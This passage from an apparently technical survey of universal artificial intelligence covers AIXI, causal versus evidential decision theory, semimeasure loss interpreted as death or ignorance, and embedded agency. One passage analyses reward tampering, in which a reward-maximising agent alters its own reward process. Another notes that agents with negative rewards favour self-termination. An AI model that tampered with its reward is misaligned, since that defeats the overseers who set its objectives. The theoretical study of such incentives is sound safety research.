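The two methods agree if the prior treats the agent's behaviour and the lever as independent. Suppose the agent presses with probability 0.9 under both hypotheses. The factor for the press then cancels, and conditioning also predicts 0.45. More generally, Wyeth and Hutter consider a joint distribution that mixes all pairs of a policy and an environment, weighting each pair by the product of the policy's weight and the environment's weight. This distribution factors into a mixture of policies and a mixture of environments, and it predicts the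 same percepts as the ordinary mixture, with the same probabilities. An agent can therefore be uncertain about its own policy without mistaking its actions for evidence about the environment.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the dispute in terms of a hidden state s that can influence both the action and the percept. Evidential decision theory uses the conditional probability

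P(e | a) = sum over s of P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

while causal decision theory uses the effect of an intervention, written with the operator "do":

P(e | do(a)) = sum over s of P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The factor P(a | s) describes how the hidden state normally influences the action. An intervention sets the action from outside, so this factor drops out. If s is the true hypothesis about the simple lever, the first formula gives 0.73 and the second 0.45.

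In Newcomb's problem, evidential reasoning earns more than causal reasoning. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either nothing or $1 million. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent initially gives the opaque box a 50% chance of being full. By the evidential formula, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. By the causal formula, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000, so an agent using it takes both. With these amounts, the evidential formula favors one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

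The toxoplasmosis problem favours causal reasoning. A parasite makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. An agent holding a kitten would enjoy petting it, but people with the parasite are more likely to do so. Evidential theory advises against petting because it is evidence of infection. Causal theory recommends petting because refusing would not remove the parasite. Everitt and colleagues judge each theory by the utility its agents end up with, and neither theory does better in both problems.

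Their main contribution is to extend the theories to repeated interaction. Causal theory has one natural extension, but evidential theory has two, depending on whether the agent treats only its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Suppose an agent might meet a kitten later and can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that conditions only on its next action sees the doctor, but one that conditions on its whole policy notices that it wouldn't pet the kitten, takes this as a sign of good health and skips the doctor.

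In all three extensions, even the causal agent treats past actions as evidence, whereas the general theory treats every action as an input. Suppose an agent at the simple lever has pressed it once and failed, and is considering pressing it again.

| How the agent treats its presses | Predicted success of the first press | Predicted success after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| all as inputs | 0.45 | 0.23 |
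| past ones as evidence, the next as an intervention | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| all as evidence | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The causal answer also depends on what the modeller counts as hidden state. We could describe the first cycle at the simple lever as a single random process, in which the agent presses with probability 0.5 and a press succeeds with probability 0.73. Every observable outcome of that cycle keeps the same probability. But this model has no hidden state for the intervention to disconnect from the action, so causal theory also predicts 0.73. Everitt and colleagues say that how to make this choice in general is an open question.

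The kernel ν(e | h, a) can contain either conditional or interventional probabilities, since it only requires a distribution over percepts for each action. The ordinary mixture gives the interventional answer because its members are kernels that don't assign probabilities to the agent's actions, so the action itself doesn't change their weights.

### Sequence models that imitate an expert

The problem arises in practice when a system learns to act by predicting records of somebody else's behaviour. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's records correctly learns that, in those records, the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, without knowing where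 the prize is, and conditions on its choice, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If the model instead treats its choice as an intervention, it correctly predicts the prize with probability 1/2.

In another experiment, a model plays a bandit with five arms. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The model assumes an expert who picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1, and it chooses its actions by sampling what the expert would do next. It ran three times with its past actions treated as evidence and three times with them treated as interventions, for 20 rounds each. With actions as evidence, one run found the best arm, another chose the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20, and the third also ended up mostly choosing a wrong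 arm. With interventions, all three runs ended up mostly choosing the best arm.

Six short runs are only an illustration, but the difference follows from the model's probabilities. If the agent treats its choice of an arm as evidence, that choice multiplies the odds that the arm is the best one, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so a failed pull doubles them overall, just as a failed press does at the simple lever. If the agent treats its choice as an intervention, only the factor of 1/3 applies. Sampling actions in this way is a form of Thompson sampling, which can be derived from the rule that actions are interventions.

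Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to language models. The text a model generates is its actions, and the user's text is its observations. If the model reads its own earlier reply as though a well-informed person had written it, it treats the reply as evidence for what the reply claims. They support this with an invented dialogue rather than measurements on a trained model. In the dialogue, a restaurant's chatbot keeps returning to its mistaken claim about the menu. They expect little harm where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and none if no hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and the observations.

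One proposal is to correct the error during training. The model predicts the expert's action and then acts on its own prediction. The expert, who knows the task, then reveals what they would have done, and the model's penalty depends on the probability it gave to that action. This requires an expert who can respond to situations that the model creates. Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, because once the model departs from the recorded action, the rest of the record no longer shows what would have happened.

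### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter ask what happens if AIXI models actions and percepts with one joint distribution. Researchers had generally assumed such an agent would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail. They start from a universal mixture over single sequences, which contains every joint distribution that a program can approximate from below. To predict the next percept, they divide the probability of the history followed by the action and the percept by the probability of the history followed by the action alone. Joint AIXI is the agent that acts optimally for these predictions.

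After history h and action a, joint AIXI weights each hypothesis νᵢ in proportion to wᵢ · νᵢ(ha), where wᵢ is the prior weight. (The printed formula omits wᵢ.) Because νᵢ(ha) includes the probability that νᵢ gave to the agent's actions, joint AIXI reasons like the evidential agent that conditions on its next action. Joint AIXI mixes the joint distributions first and then extracts percept predictions, which gives 0.73 at the simple lever. Wyeth and Hutter also describe the reverse order, extracting an environment from each hypothesis first and then mixing these environments, which gives 0.45.

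Their negative result concerns an environment that always returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as the reward. The ordinary mixture ξ learns this whatever the agent does. If w is the prior weight of this environment, ξ gives the correct rewards a total probability of at least w, however many cycles pass. This total is a product of one-step predictions, each at most 1, so the predictions must approach 1 to keep the product from falling below w.

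The joint mixture lacks this guarantee because its hypotheses also have to predict the actions. We can see the danger with two hypotheses:

- Coin flips: the agent chooses each action with probability 0.5, and the reward always copies it.
- Habit: the agent chooses action 1 with probability 0.9, and the reward copies the action with probability 0.6.

Suppose the agent always chooses 1. In each cycle, the coin-flip hypothesis assigns the action and reward a probability of 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, while the habit hypothesis assigns them 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54. The odds of the habit hypothesis therefore grow by 8% per cycle, and the predicted chance of a copy falls towards 0.6. The coin-flip hypothesis loses probability because it predicted the actions badly, even though it predicted every reward perfectly.

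In the universal mixture, always choosing 1 causes no lasting problem, because some hypothesis predicts both the actions and the rewards correctly. The same holds for any computable action sequence. But Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that for some incomputable action sequence, the joint mixture never settles on the copying rule. The total probability it gives to the correct rewards tends to 0, while the ordinary mixture's stays above a positive constant.

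Normalising the universal mixture removes this failure. The mixture's predictions for the next symbol may sum to less than 1, so normalisation divides each prediction by their sum. With this change, another theorem from the same 2011 paper implies that the predicted probability of the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever actions the agent takes, in every deterministic environment of AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, including the copying environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with random percepts, such as the lever, but leave the question open.

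The negative result is also limited because it assumes that an adversary picks the worst possible actions. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because joint AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than any hypothesis in its class. Its history therefore doesn't come from a distribution it considers possible, and realizability fails for the actions even in a simple environment. But the agent might never choose the damaging sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. They take the difficulty of proving anything about it as a justification for Hutter's original decision to mix environments and leave actions as inputs.

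## Environments that may stop producing percepts

In almost all the worked examples so far, the environment has answered every action with a percept. AIXI's class also contains environments that may at some point return nothing. Returning nothing differs from returning a blank observation with a reward of 0, which is still a percept and leads to another cycle. If no percept arrives, the history stops growing and the agent never acts again. In such an environment, the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to less than 1. Researchers disagree about what the missing probability means, and an agent can act differently depending on the interpretation.

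### Why a universal agent has to include them

Approximating AIXI's mixture requires listing the programs that describe environments. It is easy to list all programs, for example in order of length, but some of them eventually stop producing percepts, either because they halt or because they run forever without further output. Ideally the list would exclude these, but no algorithm can list exactly the programs that never stop producing percepts.

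To see why, suppose an algorithm could list all programs that return a reward of 0 or 1 after every action, as p₁, p₂, p₃, … We could then write a new program that in cycle t runs pₜ on the actions so far and returns the opposite of pₜ's reward for that cycle. Since every pₜ always returns a reward, the new program does too, so it must be on the list as some pₖ. But then in cycle k it returns the opposite of its own reward, which is impossible.

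Watching the programs run doesn't help either, because one that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print something in the next. The mixture therefore includes them all. A program can read fair coin flips, which makes its output random. The probability of a sequence is then the chance that the program's output begins with it. Leike notes that, for sequences without actions, such programs produce exactly the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below.

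### The chronological semimeasure condition

An environment that may stop satisfies a weaker version of the consistency equation, with an inequality in place of the equals sign:

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ sum over eₜ₊₁ of ν(e₁…eₜ₊₁ ‖ a₁…aₜ₊₁)

This has to hold for all percepts and all actions, including aₜ₊₁. An environment that meets the condition is a chronological semimeasure. If the two sides are always equal and the empty sequence has probability 1, it is a measure, like the environments in earlier sections. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the semimeasure loss in one cycle as

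L(h, a) = 1 − sum over e of ν(e | h, a)

For example, each press of a faulty lever might have a 0.1 chance of returning nothing and ending the interaction, with the lever otherwise working as usual.

| Previous action | Current action | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any, or none | w | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w | p | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.1 |
| p, or none | p | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

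With a measure, the sum on the right of the condition is the same whatever the next action is, but here it can vary. A first press earns 0 with probability 0.81. If the agent then presses again, the probabilities of the possible continuations sum to 0.729, and if it waits, they sum to 0.81. The second action affects only whether a second percept arrives. The first percept keeps its probability of 0.81, so the lever still meets the chronological condition. But we can no longer recover the probabilities for one cycle by summing those for two, so a definition has to give the probabilities for each length separately.

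Even if a program can approximate a semimeasure's contextual form from below, there may be no program that does the same for the kernel's one-step probabilities. Leike gives a short proof, due to Tom Sterkenburg, for Solomonoff's prior M, the counterpart of AIXI's mixture for sequences without actions. Suppose a program could approximate M's one-step probabilities from below. We could then build a sequence of the symbols a and b in stages. At each stage, we search for a continuation after which M gives a a probability above 1/2, and append that continuation followed by b. The search always succeeds, because M gives a a probability above 1/2 after enough repetitions of a. The resulting sequence is computable, so M must eventually give each of its symbols a probability close to 1. But M gives the b appended at every stage a probability below 1/2, which is a contradiction.

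### Finite histories as outcomes

The ordinary construction of the history distribution covers infinite histories only, and it needs probabilities that sum to 1. Wyeth and Hutter extend it by adding every finite history as a possible outcome. Their theorem gives exactly one probability measure P on finite and infinite histories together such that, for every history h,

ν^π(h) = P(the run stops at h or at some extension of h) + P(the run is infinite and begins with h)

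The probability of stopping exactly at h is then the probability of reaching h minus the total probability of the histories that extend h by one cycle. The proof again uses Carathéodory's theorem. Leike credits the correspondence to a textbook by Li and Vitányi and to work by Hay.

Wyeth and Hutter then give a set S of infinite histories the probability P(S), plus the probability of stopping at any finite history whose infinite continuations all lie in S. The result is no longer additive. Suppose a sequence of fair coin flips has a 1/2 chance of never starting. The set of sequences that begin with heads gets 1/4, as does the set that begins with tails. The set of all sequences gets 1, because it contains every continuation of the empty sequence and so also gets the 1/2 chance of never starting. Other extensions to sets of infinite histories may exist, but this is the only one that fits the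 intended meaning of the loss.

Their "perilous" environment shows how the loss affects a decision. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has weight 2^(−t), so the weights sum to 1. An agent that always takes action 1 gets a value of 1. If it always takes action 2, the reward of cycle t arrives with probability 2^(−t), and the value is

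2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The distribution over finite histories gives the same number. The run stops after exactly k percepts with probability 1/2^(k+1), and by then the agent has collected a reward of 2 · (1 − 2^(−k)). Averaging over k gives 2/3. Action 1 is therefore better, as long as we count the reward after the interaction ends as zero.

### The loss as a chance of death

Martin and colleagues interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it dies. A policy chooses the next action from a history that ends in a percept, so an agent that receives no percept can't act again. Death probabilities can follow any pattern in this model, because for every pattern there is a semimeasure whose losses match it.

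A more common way to model death is a state that the agent can never leave. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent if this state has reward 0. For any environment μ, they construct an environment μ′ with one extra percept, the death percept, whose reward is 0. All other percepts keep their probabilities. The death percept gets the probability that was missing in μ, and once it has appeared, it appears in every later cycle. The probabilities in μ′ therefore sum to 1. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because ordinary percepts contribute the same amount to the value in each and the death percept contributes 0.

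Death has an implicit reward of 0 because the terms for percepts that never arrive are left out of the sum. This reward stays at 0 when the designer changes the other rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the range becomes −1 to 0 and death is the best possible outcome. Such a shift doesn't affect the best policy when the environment is a measure, since percepts then never stop. If the interaction may end, a policy receives the added constant only while percepts keep coming, so a negative constant penalises survival.

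If we add a constant c to both rewards in the perilous environment, always taking action 1 has value 1 + c and always taking action 2 has value (2 + c)/3. Action 1 is better only if c is above −1/2. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, the values become 0 and 1/3, so the agent now prefers the action that tends to end the interaction.

Martin and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end the interaction at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest a safety measure based on this result, in which an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, rather than improve itself into a superintelligence. They warn that such an agent would itself be a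 risk and that a relatively safe means of self-destruction would be hard to design. The idea also requires the agent to model its destruction as the end of all percepts, because an agent that expects someone to restart it would have no such incentive to destroy itself.

### Counting rewards from runs that end

The value of 2/3 includes every reward that arrives, even if the interaction ends later. The infinite-horizon definition in Hutter's 2005 book instead weights the total reward of the first m cycles by the probability that all m percepts arrive, then takes the limit as m goes to infinity. Only runs that never end contribute to this limit, so always taking action 2 in the perilous environment has value 0.

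Leike and Hutter give an example in which the 2005 definition makes the agent choose the worse action. One action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward ε and the environment continues forever with rewards of 0. Under the 2005 definition, the first action has value 0, so the agent chooses the second. The Bellman equation adds each reward as it arrives, so it correctly assigns the first action a higher value. The two definitions agree for measures.

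The Bellman equation also makes AIXI easier to approximate. When rewards are never negative, including more cycles can only increase the expected total, so a program can approach that total from below. Under the 2005 definition, the total can also fall as more cycles are included, because rewards stop counting when a run ends. With the Bellman equation, for any ε > 0, a program can find in the limit a policy within ε of AIXI's optimal value, by printing guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Leike and Hutter prove that this is impossible for some universal machines and some ε under the 2005 definition with an infinite horizon.

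### What a survivor learns

A Bayesian agent has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can't learn this from its own death. Suppose the agent has the faulty lever but gives equal prior weight to the faulty and the ordinary lever. The two levers give rewards in the same proportions, so the size of a reward doesn't help the agent tell them apart. Each percept that follows a press multiplies the odds of the faulty lever by 0.9.

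| Presses survived | Posterior weight of the faulty lever | Predicted chance that the next press ends the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 22 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 44 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The true chance is 0.1 throughout. The only evidence that would favour the faulty lever is the end of the interaction, and the agent can never update on that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. The agent is still well calibrated relative to its prior. If half of all agents had a faulty lever, only about 1% of those that survived 44 presses would have one, but the agents in that 1% would underestimate their risk a hundredfold.

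Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to 0 in every computable environment, including dangerous ones. This is compatible with on-policy convergence, by which a Bayesian agent learns the true value of its own policy, because both results concern only runs that last forever. An agent that keeps pressing the faulty lever is certain to be cut off eventually, so a statement about the limit that holds with probability 1 implies nothing about it. If surviving forever has a positive probability, the true risk per cycle must also tend to 0 on the runs that survive, so the estimate ends up correct.

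The estimate falls only for actions the agent takes. An agent that always waits keeps the weight of the faulty lever at 0.5, because both levers are safe when it waits. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that never jumps off a cliff. It can become sure that it will live forever while still believing that a jump would kill it.

### The loss as a defect to normalise away

The equivalence theorem shows that two models of death agree, but it doesn't show that the loss in AIXI's mixture measures a real danger. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it does. A program may predict well for a thousand cycles and then get stuck in a loop, but that is no reason to expect the world to end.

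Probability can also be lost when every program runs forever. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which Leike discusses, works like Solomonoff's prior but divides each program's weight by the time the program takes to print the sequence. Longer sequences take longer to print, so some probability is lost at every step.

If the loss is only a defect, one can divide it out. Solomonoff's normalisation, written here for an environment, is

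ν_norm(e | h, a) = ν(e | h, a) / (sum over e′ of ν(e′ | h, a))

Normalization keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two percepts and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The faulty lever becomes the ordinary lever, since 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9 and 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8. In the perilous environment, action 2 now gives a reward of 2 every time, so always taking it has value 2, which is better than taking action 1.

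The formula fails if all the probability is lost, because the sum is then 0. This never happens to the universal mixture, which always includes some program that continues. Normalising before mixing can give a different result from normalising after. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to the faulty lever and the dull lever. The dull lever never stops, and a press after a wait succeeds with probability 0.1. After a wait, the mixture gives a successful press a probability of 0.41 and a failed one 0.54, so normalising gives success 0.41 / 0.95, or about 0.43. If we normalise each lever first, we get 0.45. Normalising after mixing gives less influence to a member that often fails to produce a percept.

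The cost is that the normalised mixture is harder to compute. Leike works this out for three versions of Solomonoff's prior.

| Version | Probability of a whole sequence | Probability of a continuation |
|---|---|---|
| M itself | approximable from below | computable in the limit |
| M after normalisation | computable in the limit | computable in the limit |
| only programs that never stop | not computable in the limit | not computable in the limit |

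(For the last row, Leike proves this only for certain universal machines.)

Normalised M can't be approximated from below by a program. If it could, a program could also find upper bounds, since the probabilities sum to 1, and so compute normalised M's predictions to any precision. It could then build a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing the symbol with the lower probability under normalised M, up to a small error. The sequence's probability under normalised M would fall towards 0 as it grew longer. But the sequence would be computable, so its probability under M would stay above some positive constant. Normalising never lowers a sequence's probability, so this is a contradiction.

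An agent mostly needs the probabilities of continuations, and normalisation does not make these harder to compute at this coarse level of classification. The third version, which removes the programs that stop, makes both kinds of probability harder to compute. Keeping a program requires knowing that it prints infinitely many symbols, which cannot be established by running it for any finite time.

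### The loss as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose a third interpretation, in which the missing probability could belong to any continuation and the agent has no basis for dividing it up. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability measures, called a credal set, which contains every measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. For the sequence of coin flips with a 1/2 chance of never starting, the set contains every measure that gives heads on the first flip a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, provided the measure also meets the lower bounds for later flips.

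An agent with a set of measures needs a rule for combining them. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a utility u ≥ 0 is

∫ from 0 to ∞ of ν(u ≥ b) db

For a probability measure, the integral is the ordinary expected value. For a semimeasure, a run that stops counts towards ν(u ≥ b) only if every possible continuation would bring the utility to at least b. The integral therefore equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set, and an agent that maximises it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

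We can calculate it for an agent that always takes action 2 in the perilous environment. The only possible rewards there are 1 and 2, so even the worst continuation pays 1 per cycle. The agent is sure of a utility of 1 before it starts. After k percepts, which arrive with probability 2^(−k), it is sure of 2 − 2^(−k), and each further percept raises the guarantee by half as much as the one before. The integral is

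1 + 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 + … = 4/3

This is more than the value of 1 for action 1, so the agent takes action 2. If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation gives no reward and the integral drops to 2/3, the same as under the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral always equals the value from the Bellman equation when rewards are never negative and can be 0. In this case, both assign a value of 0 to the missing future.

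| Treatment of the loss | Value of always taking action 2 | Better action | Can adding a constant to all rewards change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| only runs that never end count | 0 | 1 | yes |
| death, worth 0 | 2/3 | 1 | yes |
| ignorance, rewards 0, 1 and 2 possible | 2/3 | 1 | no |
| ignorance, rewards 1 and 2 possible | 4/3 | 2 | no |
| normalised | 2 | 2 | no |

Under the ignorance interpretation, adding a constant to every possible reward also raises the value of the worst continuation, so every policy's value rises by the same amount. The second and third rows agree only because the lowest reward is 0. If the rewards are −2, −1 and 0, action 2 is better under the death interpretation, but action 1 is still better under the ignorance interpretation.

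The ignorance interpretation also has a weakness, because ignorance does not require an agent to assume the worst. Another agent with the same credal set could assume the best and value action 2 at 2. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge this, describe their analysis as exploratory, and suggest looking for a normalisation with a philosophical justification instead. The worst case ranges over all infinite histories, including those with actions that the agent's policy would never take. This makes no difference for a sum of rewards if a reward of 0 may follow any action, but it can matter for a utility that depends on the actions.

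### Which results carry over

The product formula for the history distribution still holds, but the probabilities of all histories of t cycles may sum to less than 1. A mixture of semimeasures is a semimeasure, and the posterior weights keep the same formula. Under both the death and the ignorance interpretations, a policy's value in the mixture at the start is the weighted average of its values in the members. Normalising the mixture breaks this rule, as we saw for a single prediction, where the two values were 0.43 and 0.45.

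Optimal policies still exist for discounted rewards between 0 and 1, because the bound on the effect of distant rewards still holds. With general utilities, the death interpretation requires a utility for each finite history as well. Wyeth and Hutter extend the continuity condition so that the utility of stopping very late must be close to that of continuing forever. Otherwise an agent might have no optimal policy because it could always gain by stopping a little later, as with the undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/n.

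Unlike the Choquet integral, which always treats a stopped run as if it had continued in the worst possible way, the death interpretation can make stopping better than every possible continuation. But the integral has an advantage in computability. If a program can approximate both the utility and the environment from below, a program can also approximate the optimal value at the start from below, because finding more probability can only raise the utility that the agent is sure of. Under the death interpretation this can fail, because finding more probability for a percept with a negative reward lowers the value.

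An entropy-seeking agent ignores rewards and explores by seeking percepts to which its mixture assigns low probability. Leike notes that this agent may fail to explore correctly if the mixture is an unnormalised semimeasure, even when the environments are deterministic.

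## The assumption that the agent is separate from its environment

In the general theory, the agent acts on its environment from outside. Wyeth and Hutter compare the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game runs their brain. This picture, called the dualistic model, combines five claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

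| Claim | A chess program | A case where the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment affect each other only through actions and percepts | Only moves and the result pass between the program and its opponent | A robot's motors overheat its own processor |
| Nothing in the environment can change or copy the policy | Moving pieces cannot rewrite the program | A fall damages a robot's memory |
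| The environment responds to actions, not to the policy behind them | The opponent sees only the moves | The opponent owns a copy of the program |
| Computation costs nothing | True if there is no clock | Thinking drains a robot's battery |
| The environment waits for each action | The position stays the same while the program thinks | A car keeps moving |

### Contact outside actions and percepts

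An environment's kernel takes only the history and the current action as inputs. Suppose heat from the agent's processor warms the lever, so that a press succeeds more often after a long calculation. Two agents with the same history and action can then have different chances of success, so no single kernel fits both. For one fixed deterministic program, the history determines how much the agent computes, so that agent has a kernel. But kernels are meant to let us calculate what different agents would earn, and we can't do that by combining this kernel with another policy.

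An agent can also have the means to interfere with the process that produces its reward, which is called *reward tampering*. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021) analyses when an agent has an incentive to do this, either by changing the function that computes the reward or by changing that function's inputs, and describes design principles that together remove it. In the general theory, tampering does not violate the separation, which prevents the environment from changing the policy but does not prevent the agent from changing how its reward is produced. If some sequence of actions makes the reward module return 1 forever, the kernel includes this fact, and an agent that maximises reward takes those actions.

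### Changing or copying the agent

Suppose a hardware fault makes the agent wait forever after its first wait at the lever. With γ = 0.9, an agent that assumes nothing can change its policy expects 0.379 from alternating between waiting and pressing, so it waits and never earns anything. Always pressing would have earned 0.1. We can represent this loss by modelling the fault as part of the environment. The fragile lever, which breaks at the first wait, has the same effect on rewards, and an agent that gives it enough weight never waits. This substitute is less natural if the fault installs a program with other goals, because we then have to treat everything the new program does as the environment's behaviour and assume that the old agent's actions no longer have any effect.

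Copying an agent leaves its policy intact but lets others find out what the agent would do. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that do this in practice. The environment creates an untrained copy of the agent, trains it on the same history as the original, and can then run it on a different history. In one example, the copy sees the real history with all rewards set to 0, and the environment rewards the agent for acting as the copy does, so the agent gets the most reward by ignoring its rewards.

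In the lever example, policies A and B differ only after histories that neither reaches, such as p0. An environment that contains a copy of the agent can run the copy on p0 and reward A but not B, even though both have the same history. A kernel of the form ν(e | h, a) cannot represent this environment, because its percept probabilities depend only on the history and the current action.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such problems as cases where the world contains several "approximately you-shaped pieces". It also describes a difficulty for an agent that knows its own source code. Standard Bayesian reasoning gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including what the code will output, so the agent knows its action before it has compared the alternatives. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10 and is certain that it will take the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is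 then true in ordinary logic because its condition is false, and an agent that relied on it would take the $5. A kernel avoids this because it has a value for every action, including those the agent never takes. An agent that is part of its own world model has to construct such values first.

### Environments that respond to the policy

An ordinary environment may predict the agent's next action from the history, but a predictor that can inspect the policy has more to go on. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learning agents in environments whose kernel takes the agent's current policy as a further input:

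ν(e | h, a, π)

Consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box with probability q, where q is the probability that the agent's policy takes only that box. The expected payoff is

1,000,000 · q + 1,000 · (1 − q)

This is highest at q = 1, so the best policy always takes one box. But for any fixed q, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more on average than taking one, because the prediction depends on the policy's probabilities and not on how the agent's random choice turns out. An agent that compares the average payoffs of the two actions therefore shifts towards taking both. As it does, the opaque box is full less often, and the agent ends up with only the $1,000.

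A policy is *ratifiable* if it only chooses actions that are optimal given that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Bell and colleagues prove that value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and favour actions with higher estimates, cannot converge to a policy that isn't ratifiable. They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some environments a learning agent normally can't converge to one, and so doesn't converge at all.

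A simple example of the second problem is a machine that samples an action from the agent's own policy and gives a reward of 1 if the agent does something else. If the agent presses with probability q and otherwise waits, pressing is rewarded with probability 1 − q and waiting with probability q. The two actions are equally good only at q = 1/2, where the agent averages 0.5 per cycle. An agent that takes the action with the higher estimate 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time averages only 2 · 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.095 per cycle. It keeps switching between them because whichever action it favours soon has the lower estimate. An agent that adjusts its probabilities gradually can settle at 1/2 here, because pressing more often makes pressing less rewarding.

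In an ordinary environment, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every stochastic one. This fails for the guessing machine, because always pressing and always waiting both earn 0.

In Newcomb's problem, we can restore an ordinary kernel by considering only deterministic policies. The opaque box is then always full if the policy takes only that box, and always empty if it takes both. We can therefore write a kernel in which the action determines whether the box contains the million, and an agent that plans with this kernel takes one box. This works because the prediction concerns only the current choice. It doesn't help when the environment depends on what the agent would do after other histories, as with policies A and B.

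*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that neither causal nor evidential decision theory accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. In the version above, the agent's policy affects what is in the box but its action does not, so it matters whether the agent evaluates policies or actions.

### The cost and speed of thinking

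In the general theory, a policy returns an action after every history, however long the calculation would take, and the environment does not change until the action arrives. Suppose the lever does not pause for the agent and treats each cycle the agent spends thinking as a wait. An agent that can press only once every n cycles, for n ≥ 2, earns 0.8 per press, or 0.8/n per cycle. With n = 2, it happens to alternate between waiting and pressing, and earns 0.4 per cycle. With n = 10, it earns 0.08 per cycle, less than the 0.1 it would get by pressing every cycle without thinking.

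We can describe this situation with ordinary cycles by choosing a fast clock and a default action for when the agent hasn't responded yet. The environment then fits the framework, but most policies are no longer available, because the agent's program has to fit into the machine's memory and produce an action within one cycle. For a given machine there are finitely many such programs, so one of them is best, but it may earn far less than the optimal policy of the general theory. Finding the best program also takes computation, which the theory again ignores.

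### One agent's subjective environment

When several agents interact, each is part of the others' environment. Suppose two agents act at the same time. Let σ(e, e′ | h, h′, a, a′) be the probability that they receive the percepts e and e′, given their histories h and h′ and their actions a and a′. The first agent sees only h, a and e. Its *subjective environment* averages over everything else:

σ₁(e | h, a) = sum over h′, a′ and e′ of P(h′ | h) · π₂(a′ | h′) · σ(e, e′ | h, h′, a, a′)

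Here P(h′ | h) is the probability of the second agent's history given the first agent's. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) defines an agent's subjective environment, for any number of agents, by summing the joint history distribution over the histories that agent doesn't see.

P(h′ | h) does not depend on the first agent's policy. The policy's probabilities depend only on h, so they multiply the probability of every possible h′ by the same factor, which cancels. The subjective environment is therefore an ordinary environment, and all the earlier definitions apply to it.

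In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails in every round. The first player wins a reward of 1 if the sides match, and the second if they differ. If the second player picks a side by a fair coin flip at the start and shows it forever, then in the first player's subjective environment, heads succeeds with probability 1/2 in the first round and with probability 1 after one success with heads. If the second player learns from experience instead, its learning becomes part of σ₁, and this kernel stays the same even as the second player's behaviour changes.

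This construction assumes that π₂ stays fixed when we vary π₁. This assumption is false if the two agents are copies of each other, because changing one agent's program also changes the other's, so the environment again depends on the policy.

### The grain of truth problem

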